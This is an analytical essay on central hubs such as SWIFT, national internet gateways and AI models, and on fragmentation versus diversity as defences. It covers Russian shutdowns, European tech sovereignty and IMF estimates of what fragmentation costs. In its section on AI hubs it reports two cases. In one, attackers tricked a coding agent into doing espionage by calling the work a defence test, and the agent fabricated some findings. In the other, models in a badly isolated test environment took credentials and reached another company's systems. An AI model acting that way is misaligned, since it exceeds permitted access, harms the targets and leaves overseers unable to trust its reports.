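# Fragmentation and diversity as defences against whoever controls a central hub: trade, the internet and AI models

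## What a hub is and how controlling it gives leverage

A hub is a supplier, network or system so central that many users have no good alternative to it. One example is Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative in Belgium whose network carries payment instructions between banks. Swift's *Who we are* lists more than 12,500 connected institutions in over 200 countries and territories, and its *Annual review 2024* reports an average of about 53 million messages a day in 2024. Whoever controls a hub can threaten its users, watch them or act through it. Hub capture occurs when a party controls a hub and uses it against those who depend on it. That party may be a state, a company, an intruder or an AI model. One defence is to have several systems instead of one. For example, countries split a network into national or regional parts, buyers keep a second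 supplier, and organisations run AI models from different companies.

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but holds no money itself. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) illustrates this with a customer in one country paying a supplier in another. Few central banks open their domestic payment system to banks without a presence in the country, so the customer's bank keeps an account with a bank in the supplier's country, called its correspondent. The customer's bank uses SWIFT to instruct the correspondent to pay. The correspondent sends the money to the supplier's bank through the local payment system and deducts the sum from the account. If the two parties settle in a third country's currency, the payment also goes through correspondents in that country.

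A bank cut off from SWIFT may still have money in its correspondent account, but it has lost the fast, standardised and secure way to tell other banks where to send it. Before SWIFT, banks used telex, a network of teleprinters that carried free text. One cross-border payment often took more than ten telex messages, which staff had to authenticate through laborious procedures. A cut-off also does damage well beyond banks, because tourism, migrants' remittances, currency trading and trade finance all need cross-border payments.

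Governments have used this leverage. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) take SWIFT as one of their two main cases of states turning economic networks into weapons. They recount that in March 2012 the European Union, partly under US pressure, forbade SWIFT to serve listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a top priority in the nuclear negotiations, and it became a key part of the eventual deal. The EU used the same measure against Russia in 2022. The magazine Global Finance reports that the European Commission announced the removal of seven Russian banks from SWIFT that March and of Sberbank, the country's largest, in May.

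### Why networks grow hubs

SWIFT, the textbook example of a hub, was created as a defence against somebody else's hub, not as an instrument of coercion. In 1973 a Citibank subsidiary developed its own messaging system, MARTI, and Citibank then tried to force it on its correspondent banks, with a deadline of March 1975. European banks feared a US-led monopoly over the transmission of financial information. According to Cipriani and colleagues, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT in 1973 so that the standards would belong to all of them.

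SWIFT grew from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, for reasons that Farrell and Newman find in many networks. One is economies of scale. A secure network and a common message format cost about as much to build for a thousand banks as for a hundred, so a larger network costs less per user. A larger network is also more useful, because each member can reach more banks. Finally, newcomers tend to connect to whichever node already has the most connections, which network theorists call preferential attachment. In the simplest model, a node's chance of gaining the next link is proportional to the number it already has. A node with ten links is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with one link, so a small early lead tends to widen.

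Once a hub exists, it is hard for one member to leave by itself. A bank that moves to a rival network gains little unless the banks it deals with move too, so even a rival with a better service has to persuade a large group to switch together. Regulation can also strengthen a hub. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly position and had to open its network to more institutions. More of them joined, and dependence on SWIFT grew.

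Farrell and Newman use the record of finance and the internet to argue that global networks tend to concentrate power in a few hubs. About 300 cables now carry 97 per cent of the internet's intercontinental traffic, although its early champions thought the network immune to central control. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had earlier expected power to spread out, because global networks have several possible hubs and the gaps between other nodes fill in over time. Farrell and Newman concede that the pattern they describe has limits. The oil market has many sellers and no single point of control, so a state that tried to weaponise it would have little leverage.

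AI models only partly fit the pattern. Economies of scale clearly apply, since training a leading model is so expensive that a small number of firms in two states produce the most capable ones, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Other users are a weaker draw, since a law firm gains little directly when its rivals use the same model. Woodward and Rogoyski also recall the argument, in a leaked 2023 Google memo, that no AI laboratory had a lasting barrier against the others. A single model may become a hub for one organisation or a whole industry without the worldwide dominance that SWIFT has in payment messages.

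### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. With the chokepoint effect, the state denies others access to the hub or penalises them for using it, as happened to Iran's banks. With the panopticon effect, the state watches what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody else.

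SWIFT has been used for both. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data. SWIFT could hardly resist them because it kept a full copy of its records in Virginia. Cipriani and colleagues report that the early demands covered every message in a given period and that later ones were narrower. The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

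According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs two things to use a hub as leverage: legal or physical jurisdiction over it, and domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction, including laws, agencies and a political system that lets them act. They test the argument on cases where only one of the two is present. The United States had jurisdiction over the largest internet companies, and its statutes let it demand foreigners' data from them through the PRISM surveillance programme. It had no comparable means of ordering those companies to cut off other states, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better anyway, so it used the companies far more for surveillance than for blocking. The EU has SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office. It used SWIFT as a chokepoint only when its member states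 agreed unanimously, with prodding from the United States.

Both conditions are less strict than they sound. Farrell and Newman thought Washington might have had difficulty acting against Iran in 2012 if Europe had united in opposition. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened new penalties. The EU resisted, but SWIFT still removed key Iranian institutions, citing the stability of the financial system. A government can also get companies to comply through informal pressure, so its formal powers are a poor guide to what it can do through a private hub. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, a review of a later book on the theory, gives the example of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. In response to US pressure, payment firms stopped working with WikiLeaks, it lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage.

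Another criticism in the same book, from Bruce Jentleson, is that the theory measures the power a state holds but does not adequately address whether the target gives way. Thomas Oatley, another contributor, considers why financial sanctions helped bring Iran to negotiate but have done less against Russia. Jentleson's criticism is fair, and control of a hub is best understood as the ability to harm a target, which may or may not give way in response.

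### Leverage from withdrawal and leverage from access

A slightly different distinction is more useful for assessing defences. Leverage from withdrawal comes from being able to cut users off, and corresponds to the chokepoint effect. Leverage from access comes from operating inside users' systems, where the hub's controller can read, alter or steer what they do. The panopticon effect covers only the reading. For example, the US Treasury's subpoenas let it see from SWIFT's records who had paid whom, but gave it no means of changing a payment.

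When a hub's controller cuts users off, everyone can see it at once. Every user starts looking for an alternative, and the controller loses part of what made the hub valuable, including the view of the traffic. How much the cut-off hurts depends on how hard the hub is to replace. The controller can use its access to the traffic without anyone noticing. The United States used SWIFT data for about five years before the public knew. A user who prepares only for a cut-off may therefore have no protection against surveillance.

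An AI model used by many organisations could provide both. Most organisations use a model over the internet, and it runs on computers that its vendor (the company that sells access to it, usually also its developer) owns or rents. The vendor can close a customer's account or retire the model, and whatever the customer has built on it then stops working. The model also has to read contracts, patient notes or source code to do the work it is given. When it runs as an agent (a program that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps), it may also write code, send messages and change records.

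Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case that shows some of what an agent can do inside a network. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators tricked Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as a test of defences. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, looking for vulnerabilities, collecting passwords, moving from machine to machine and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented enough results that people had to check its findings. A model that an organisation has installed on purpose would not have to break in, because it starts with the permissions that these attackers were trying to steal.

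One kind of leverage can also exist without the other. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The developer can't cut off a customer who does this by closing their account, but the model still reads and writes in the same places as before.

### Who would hold an AI hub

It is fairly clear that governments hold the leverage in SWIFT, acting through an organisation that would have preferred not to be involved. Three different parties could hold the leverage in an AI model, and a defence against one may give no protection against the others.

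The most familiar controller of an AI hub is the vendor. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the means of leverage a technology company can use, including licensing terms, technical interfaces, the allocation of scarce capacity, and decisions to support some customers or countries and drop others. A vendor could also retrain the model to give advice that favours the vendor's interests.

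The vendor has to obey a government's law, and that government can demand data or forbid sales even if the vendor objects. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers.

The third candidate is the model itself, if it pursued ends that neither its vendor nor any government had set. Whether anything like this has happened is disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed to be isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue, a phrase that Woodward and Rogoyski reject. In their view the models followed their instructions, which were to find complex paths through a computer system, and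 the failure lay with the people who had switched safeguards off and isolated the test badly. They may well be right about the blame, but the model still belongs on the list. The intrusion is the same for the target company whether the model had a purpose of its own or only lacked limits, and on their own account a system that pursues a goal without grasping what its operator intended will take routes that the operator would never have approved.

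Buying from two vendors in the same country protects a customer from arbitrary decisions by either one, but not from the government that has authority over both. Likewise, buying two AI products from different sellers protects a customer from a dispute with one seller, but if both products are built on the same model, the customer still depends on that model.

### Separate systems, several suppliers

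Fragmentation means separate systems with barriers between them, as when China excluded the big American internet platforms and domestic competitors grew up in their absence. Diversity means several suppliers within one open system, among which users can choose and switch, as buyers of oil do. A fragmented world may contain very little diversity. If each bloc has a single payment network or a single approved AI model, users have swapped a foreign hub for a domestic one. The distinction bears on what countries mean by digital sovereignty, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* defines as the practical ability to change suppliers, protect data, audit systems and keep essential services running, and explicitly not as self-sufficiency.

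A user with several suppliers still has to decide how to use them. One option is standby, which means keeping a supplier in reserve until another fails. Another is comparison, which means putting the same question to more than one supplier and checking the answers against each other. A third is partition, which means giving each supplier a separate share of the work. A family that keeps its savings in two banks does this, and a thief who gets into one account can reach only the money in it.

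SWIFT uses two of these methods internally. It runs three data centres, in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and if one fails the others can carry all the traffic. After the Europeans objected to American surveillance, it also divided its message processing into a European and a North American zone, and Cipriani and colleagues state that US surveillance cannot reach traffic within the European one. The spare data centres could not have helped an Iranian bank in 2012, because all three belonged to SWIFT, which had been ordered to disconnect it.

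The value of a defence therefore depends on who controls the hub and what they can do with it. A standby supplier weakens the main supplier's threat to withdraw, but while the standby is unused, the main supplier sees everything it saw before. Comparing two vendors' models may expose one that gives slanted answers, but both vendors then see the same documents. Dividing the work among vendors limits what any one of them can see or alter, although each is still the only one handling its share. Users of fragmentation or diversity have to weigh how much leverage the defence takes from whoever controls the hub against what they give up for it.

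## The case for separate national and regional systems

A government that fears depending on a foreign hub can build its own. Supporters of this approach argue that whoever runs a network or service is legally bound to obey the government of the country they run it from, which can order them to cut foreigners off or hand over foreigners' data. An alliance gives little protection, because the order may come without warning, leaving no time to build a replacement. Supporters therefore think a state should own a system it can run alone, and have it ready before any dispute starts.

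Governments with little else in common have argued this way. In 2014 Russia's communications minister, Nikolai Nikiforov, called for a United Nations reform that would give national governments control of the internet, so that nobody could deliberately disconnect a country's part of it. He named the United States as a possible threat, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Wants State Control of Root Internet Infrastructure*. The memorandum explaining Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 cites the "aggressive nature" of the US cyber strategy of 2018, as ICANN's *Country Focus Report* (2021) records. (ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, maintains the internet's global system of names.)

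The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, made the case for separate systems after the US directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the Council called the episode the arrival of the "kill switch", a threat Europeans had discussed for months. It also recalled two earlier withdrawals. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents, after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

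These cases, like that of Iran's banks, show that being cut off from services is a real danger. It is much less clear that anybody could or would cut a whole country off the internet, so the case for separate systems is stronger for services than for internet access itself.

### The layers of a splinternet

A splinternet is an internet divided into national or regional parts by law, filtering or separate technical systems. A country can separate at one layer and stay connected at the others, and separating at each layer protects against a different threat.

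Computers find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the names people type into those numbers. The root, at the top of the system, is a master list that shows where to look up each ending, such as .ru or .fr. To run a separate system, a country needs its own copy of this list and a rule that its networks must use it. According to the Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS*, everyone in Russia who operates an autonomous system (a collection of networks under one management) must look names up through a national DNS, with a government-approved copy of the root. This protects only against somebody abroad deleting the country's names from the global root. If that happened, Russians could still reach Russian sites by name, although most foreigners could not.

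In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .su and the Cyrillic .рф, and ICANN refused. DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the Internet* explains that revocation would have made attempts to look up sites under those endings fail. Mikhail Yakushev, an ICANN vice president, had years earlier dismissed the fear that Russia could be cut off. The Moscow Times' *ICANN VP Says Russia Would Have to Ban Electricity* (2016) quotes him as saying that this would mean destroying every power station in the country. ICANN's conduct during a war is better evidence than his assurance, because he was speaking for the organisation under suspicion. A Russian official could still fairly answer that ICANN's refusal in 2022 does not guarantee that it would refuse again.

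**Routing.** To separate the routes its data takes, a country needs enough domestic cables and exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other, to keep domestic traffic inside its borders. A foreign operator then cannot cut or copy that traffic, though it can still do both to anything sent abroad. Russia has pursued this separation partly by concentrating its network. According to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), the number of providers has fallen, and seven with ties to the state now hold more than half of the country's internet addresses.

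**Content filtering.** To filter content, a state needs equipment between its users and the wider internet that can inspect traffic and block some of it. The usual technique, deep packet inspection, scans the content of each packet of data as it passes. Supporters present filtering as a defence against outside influence. Russian officials, for example, say that they are protecting the public from a "cognitive war" waged by the West, as the Warsaw research institute OSW recounts in *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025). Filtering does not protect a country from being cut off by a foreign power, since it only adds a domestic means of blocking traffic.

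Data localisation laws oblige companies to store data about a country's residents inside its borders. They require local servers and a regulator willing to punish companies that refuse. They address the weakness that exposed SWIFT's records to US subpoenas, but the protection is partial because a foreign company still answers to its own government wherever its servers are. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that hosting data and computing power on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but would not stop an American company from switching off its service. Localisation also puts the data within reach of the domestic police. Since August 2024 Russia has blocked several messaging apps, including Signal and Viber, for failing to store users' data in Russia and disclose it.

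The last layer is platforms, the services people use, such as search, messaging, video and, increasingly, AI models. Separation requires domestic substitutes that people will accept, or barriers high enough to leave them no choice. This is the layer where foreign withdrawals have happened. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) notes that Apple, Microsoft and Google all suspended or restricted services in Russia during the war in Ukraine. Domestic platforms are hard to build by decree, because people go where other people already are.

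### China

FREE Network's policy brief *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) describes China as the most advanced example of state control over what people see online. The government uses the Great Firewall to control access to foreign information and platforms. Inside the firewall, it monitors and influences what people do online through censorship, regulation and the cooperation of domestic technology companies. These two forms of control support each other, because the companies that developed behind the firewall answer to the Chinese state.

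The owner of a foreign platform has little leverage over Chinese people if few of them use it, so separate national platforms work as a defence. Separation works less well for AI. The French AI and Digital Council believes that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly closed much of the gap with American models by distillation (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one). If so, China relied on foreign models to build its own, even though it had its own search engines, social networks and payment apps. The Council thinks the June 2026 directive was partly an attempt to stop this.

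FREE Network cites a 2013 study by King and colleagues, which found that Chinese censors left up much criticism of the government and targeted posts that might lead people to act together. Allowing some criticism helps the government because it can learn from it about its own country, including which officials are failing.

### Russia

Russia, by contrast, began with an open network and closed it by stages. For years Russians used Western platforms freely, and individual internet providers blocked whatever was on a state list. The 2019 law requires providers to install state-supplied equipment, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that lets the regulator Roskomnadzor itself filter, slow or reroute traffic across thousands of private networks from one place. A provider that fails to install it risks a fine of up to five million roubles (about $62,500), and breaking the law more than twice can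 bring up to three years in prison. The regulator's head claimed that by August 2023 the equipment covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border links.

The Russian government described the law as insurance: if outsiders disconnected Russia, a backup system under state management would keep the country running. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, tests this by deliberately disconnecting places. TRT World's *Is Russia planning to 'log out' of the World Wide Web?* describes experiments in June and July 2021. Meduza's *Russia's federal censorship agency plans 'routine' tests disconnecting the Russian Internet* (2024) reports that the regulator was by then calling the tests routine and annual.

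In December 2024 the regulator cut off the foreign internet in Chechnya, Dagestan and Ingushetia. The cut-off lasted about 24 hours in Dagestan. YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram stopped working in the three regions, even through virtual private networks (VPNs), which normally get round blocks by sending encrypted traffic through a server elsewhere. Some services of Yandex, Russia's own search company and its largest domestic internet company, also failed, so the national system was not yet much of a backup. The Record also reports a different interpretation from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute suggested that the authorities were practising how to cut the three regions off from Telegram in a crisis, because they have Muslim majorities and a recent history of unrest. Larger disruptions followed on 14 and 15 January 2025, though Global Voices'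 *Shutting down the net* (2025) found that Russia had still not fully separated its internet.

The shutdowns then became routine. OSW cites a count of 69 in May 2025 and 655 in June, compared with 296 worldwide in all of 2024. By December there were about 2,000 a month, according to *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025). In March 2026 they reached Moscow and St Petersburg. The shutdowns affect most people because mobile networks carry between 50 and 70 per cent of Russia's data, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026).

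The official reason for the shutdowns is that Ukrainian drones navigate by mobile phone towers. This is probably partly true, but it does not explain where and when the shutdowns happen. Buryatia, some 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, is due to have restrictions until the war ends, though it has never announced a drone alert, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News in *In Buryatia, mobile internet will be blocked*. The region's leader cites a Ukrainian operation of June 2025, in which small drones launched from trailers hit airfields deep inside Russia. In late October 2026 the government restricted mobile internet in central Moscow for two international summits, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*.

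Since autumn 2025 Russian authorities have softened the shutdowns with a "whitelist" of approved sites that stay available. Users can normally open any site the state has not banned, but under the whitelist they can open only approved sites, and a VPN does not help. The list includes government portals, Yandex, the social network VK, large shops and some banks. Kolomychenko doubted that the whitelist would soon become the norm. Russia has over six million companies and sole traders, most with their own sites, and many depend on foreign hosting, security certificates and software updates that the list would also have to cover.

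She was right about the technical problem but too optimistic about the government's response, which has been to apply the whitelist widely without making it large enough to run an economy on. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports a network-monitoring company's figures showing that by July 2026 only 30.5 per cent of mobile sessions ran without restriction in the Central Federal District, the region around Moscow, and about 12 per cent in three districts on the Ukrainian border. Mobile data use fell 22 per cent nationally in the first half of the year. Even approved services failed at times, including Sberbank, the country's largest bank. In November the minister responsible said that the list, with just over 900 services on it, had almost reached its technical limit, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения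 «белого списка»* (2026).

Replacing foreign platforms has also been expensive. YouTube had 96 million monthly users in Russia in March 2024. The authorities slowed it down without formally banning it, and its traffic had fallen by 80 per cent by February 2025. VK gained most from this, yet its parent company lost nearly 95 billion roubles in 2024, over a billion dollars. The state has since promoted Max, a messaging app with payments and public services, modelled on China's WeChat. Since September 2025 sellers have had to install it on every new phone, tablet, computer and smart television. By that November it had over 55 million registered users, who mostly used it for voice calls, which the government had blocked on its foreign rivals.

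### The European case

European governments want to own more of the technology they depend on, but their current plans include nothing like a national firewall. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic suspension, the European Commission presented a package to strengthen Europe's supply of technology. The Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, a strategy for open-source software (software anyone may inspect and reuse), and a plan for digital technology in energy. The package would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud and AI services, which may provoke the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026).

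The sums attached to it include an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large AI computing centres. Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these sums are mobilisation targets, meaning money the Commission hopes to attract rather than money it has. The British defence institute RUSI, in *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, questions whether the Commission can maintain its resolve.

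The suspension gave the package's supporters their best example yet. Days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos 5 with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Afterwards the EU had to raise the matter with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own authority. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). That answer supports the premise that an alliance does not protect a country from losing access, at least in the first few weeks.

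The French AI and Digital Council wants public bodies to prefer European suppliers and wants large industrial firms to buy from them too, since new data centres will do little for independence if American companies rent most of the capacity. It also wants France and the EU to set aside part of their publicly funded computing power to develop advanced models, and warns against only building applications on top of models made by others. European models would still need foreign chips, and the Council presents its programme as a way to reduce dependence but does not promise to end it.

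Businesses have been less eager. Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, cites a survey by a cloud company in which 43 per cent of organisations said that cost and performance outweigh sovereignty when they decide where to run AI. The EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure. Mistral, the French company Europeans most often name as their champion, still trails the American laboratories. Gaia-X, an earlier project to keep data under EU rules, has moved slowly, and critics complain that American companies' involvement diluted it. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that complete independence would cost too much and that Europe should aim to control a few important points. That goal is much more modest than a system a state can run alone, and probably closer to what Europe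 can afford.

### A national gateway is also a hub

A state that can run a system alone can also turn it against its users. When a country builds its own gateway, the power to cut people off and to watch them passes from a foreign government to the domestic one.

This has happened in Russia. The government presented the national DNS as protection against foreigners deleting Russian names. It has since removed YouTube and WhatsApp from that system, so users who try to reach them are told that no such site exists, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media's *Russia Escalates Internet Censorship, Removing YouTube and WhatsApp From National Domain System*. ICANN had earlier declined to take roughly the same step against Russia. No foreign government has disconnected Russia from the internet, but the Russian government cut mobile connections about 2,000 times a month in late 2025.

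The domestic hub also gives its controller leverage through access to data. Human Rights Watch studied the manual for EcoSGE, one of the programs that run on the filtering equipment. The software can send copies of certain traffic to a separate monitoring system. The April 2023 manual also described a feature that inserts code into web pages before they reach the reader. This could let the operator act in the reader's name, although Human Rights Watch could not tell whether newer versions still have the feature. An operator with these tools could also change what people see, which the US Treasury could not do with SWIFT's records. By default, Max can also use a phone's camera and microphone and read message drafts, and it stores everything on Russian servers.

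A government can also exploit a hub more easily at home than abroad. It usually already meets Farrell and Newman's two conditions, jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to use it, and it can punish people who try to get around the hub.

Officials in Moscow need not see any of this as an objection. OSW describes control over citizens as the purpose of the whole effort, and the parliamentary elections of September 2026 as one reason for haste. The objection matters to those who want to protect the people and firms that use the network, because a national gateway may replace a remote danger to those users with a nearer one.

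It applies less strongly to Europe's plans. A subsidised cloud company or AI laboratory is not a gateway as long as customers can go elsewhere. It could become a hub if purchasing rules left public bodies with a single approved supplier. This could happen with advanced AI models, where The Next Web regards Mistral as the EU's only serious contender.

### Whether courts and voters can control a domestic hub

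Supporters of national systems reply that people can take their own government to court and vote it out, but can do neither to a foreign one. The European companies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no warning and no way to appeal. Europeans do have some say over the Commission's package, because the European Parliament, which they elect, decides on the cloud and AI law on an equal footing with the Council of member governments (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

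The reply has some force where the rules are public, the courts are independent and a government can lose an election. It fails in Russia, which meets none of these conditions. Under the old system, people could see what the state had banned by checking the blacklist. The new equipment also blocks sites that are on no public list, and officials tend to deny having blocked them, which leaves little to challenge in court. The whitelist has no published criteria and no open way for companies to apply. The courts have helped to enforce the system. In 2023, one in St Petersburg fined the head of a provider's IT department for disconnecting the filtering equipment. Voters are no better able to challenge the system, because the state uses the same equipment to block independent news and opposition parties' sites.

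The Russian government has been slower to restrict the internet because doing so harms its own interests. FREE Network describes two trade-offs that any censoring state faces: shutdowns damage the economy, and silencing critics deprives the government of information about its own officials. Both are visible in Russia. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Cracks Down on Internet* reports complaints from business, political and military leaders. For a long time the authorities also tolerated pro-war bloggers who criticise the army on Telegram, because closing them down would remove one of the last honest sources on conditions at the front. This kind of pressure comes from people the government needs, and it does little for anyone else.

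Democracies have a different weakness, because their governments can act in secret. Voters could not object to the US Treasury's use of SWIFT's records until newspapers revealed it. Courts and voters can therefore respond far more readily to a shutdown than to surveillance, which they may never hear about. Users are safer if they can also switch suppliers. The French AI and Digital Council asks for portability and interoperability rules that would let customers move their data and work between suppliers. These rules would protect Europeans against domestic suppliers as well as foreign ones.

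## The case for one integrated system under common rules, and what leaving it would cost

A state that builds its own systems loses some of the benefits of shared ones. Three international organisations have tried to measure that loss: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble; the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements; and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They hold that integration makes nearly every country better off, and that agreeing on rules is a cheaper way to restrain abuse than separating. Much of their evidence comes from staff papers, which the organisations publish without endorsing every conclusion.

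### What integration earns, and how rules would protect it

Countries gain from trade because each can concentrate on what it makes best and buy the rest from whoever makes it more cheaply. Firms that sell to a larger market spread their fixed costs over more customers and face more competitors. Firms also learn foreign techniques from the machines and parts they import. In the IMF staff note *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, Aiyar, Chen and colleagues (2023) credit trade with helping poorer countries catch up and lowering prices for poorer households in rich countries. They concede that in many rich countries the gains went disproportionately to skilled workers and owners of capital.

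They expect separation to be especially inefficient where a common platform lets many parties check transactions quickly, as in cross-border payments. A bank that had to maintain links to several rival networks would lose part of what it gained when SWIFT replaced telex.

Aiyar and colleagues propose different kinds of agreement for different degrees of trust. Where countries want the same thing, as with preventing pandemics, all of them should negotiate together. If those talks stall, a smaller group can go ahead and leave its agreement open for others to join. A government that insists on acting alone could still impose sanctions, but it should commit in advance to "guardrails" that limit the harm to others, such as safe corridors for food and medicine. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) extends the idea to finance.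 Governments would limit the seizure of each other's assets and keep payment systems able to work with one another.

Rules like these don't require anyone to build a second network or give up any trade. They protect users only if the strongest states obey them, and the recent record is poor. From 1995 the WTO settled disputes in two stages. A panel ruled on the complaint, and either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body. The United States blocked the appointment of new members, and the Appellate Body stopped working in 2019 as a result. Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can halt the dispute by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

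*Cold War II?* (2023), an IMF address to a congress of economists, admits that the system was never built to resolve trade conflicts over national security. Governments often cite national security when they cut others off, so the rules are weakest where users of a hub most need them. A hub's owner may still have reason to accept limits, since users who trust it are less likely to leave. But the three organisations have much better evidence that separation is expensive than that rules prevent abuse, and none of the estimates below measures how much abuse a rule would stop.

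### Four studies behind one range

Geoeconomic fragmentation is a policy-driven reversal of economic integration, often between rival blocs. Aiyar and colleagues exclude changes not caused by such policy, such as consumers spending more on services, which countries trade less than goods. Their note gives the best-known estimates of what fragmentation might cost. Trade barriers alone could reduce world output by between 0.2 and almost 7 per cent. If the blocs also stopped sharing technology, known as technological decoupling, the loss could reach 8 to 12 per cent in some countries.

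These figures come from a survey of four studies that cover different policies and use different models, so the range between them is not a forecast's margin of error. Aiyar and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly and attach no probabilities to them. The 7 per cent is a share of world output, while the 12 per cent is the loss in the worst-affected places.

Both ends of the trade range come from the same work, later published as *Fragmentation in Global Trade* (Bolhuis, Chen and Kett, 2023). Bolhuis, Chen and Kett compiled 2019 data on 145 countries, covering 136 commodities and 24 manufacturing and service sectors. They built a model in which each industry buys inputs from others at home and abroad, then blocked trade between certain countries. In the model, buyers who lose a supplier turn to more expensive ones, and the higher prices pass along the supply chain to everyone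 who uses the product.

In the mild scenario modelled by Bolhuis and colleagues, the United States and EU stop all trade with Russia and stop trading high-technology goods with China, while the rest of the world trades freely with everyone. World output falls by 0.3 per cent, and low-income countries gain a little because some of the lost trade moves to them. In the severe scenario, the United States and EU stop all trade with both Russia and China. Every other country must side with whichever of the United States and China it trades with more, and stops trading with the other side. World output falls by 2.3 per cent, and output in low-income countries falls by 4.3 per cent. Under other assumptions from the literature about how easily buyers can switch suppliers, the world loss in the severe scenario ranges from 1.9 to 7.0 per cent.

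All of these are long-run figures, which assume that firms have had time to find new suppliers. The model is static, so it compares the economy before and after but leaves out the years between. It also leaves out any effect on technology.

Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, focus on how trade spreads technology. In their model, producers come across new ideas through the inputs they import and learn more from more productive suppliers, so each industry's productivity growth depends on whom it buys from. They set the strength of this learning so that the model reproduced countries' actual growth. An importer who chooses a supplier by price does not consider what the rest of the country might learn, so market prices do not reflect the learning lost when a country stops buying from more productive suppliers.

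Góes and Bekkers modelled a world divided into a Western and an Eastern bloc according to how similar countries' foreign policies were, with no neutral group, and made trade between the blocs prohibitively expensive. The long-run loss of welfare reached 12 per cent in some regions. Poorer regions lost most, because they had the most to learn from richer ones. When Latin America and the Caribbean moved from the Western bloc to the poorer Eastern one, that region's loss became significantly larger. When they removed this learning from the model, losses were substantially smaller everywhere and differed less between regions. When only electronics decoupled, the sector where governments have so far done most to decouple, losses ranged from 0.4 to 1.9 per cent.

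The two other studies in the survey fall between these extremes. The IMF's 2022 outlook for Asia and the Pacific grouped countries into blocs by their United Nations votes on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It estimated that ending trade in energy and high-technology goods between the blocs would cost 1.2 per cent of world output, or 1.5 per cent with further barriers in other sectors. Cerdeiro and others (2021) added the effects one at a time, starting with trade barriers, then the movement of workers and capital into less productive industries, then slower learning from abroad. The worst-hit countries lost 8.5 per cent, but some countries gained in the mildest scenarios.

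A single figure for "the cost of fragmentation" therefore means very little without the scenario behind it. No government has proposed the complete break between blocs that the severe scenarios describe. Europe's technology package, for example, is much closer to decoupling in one sector.

### Why the range is so wide

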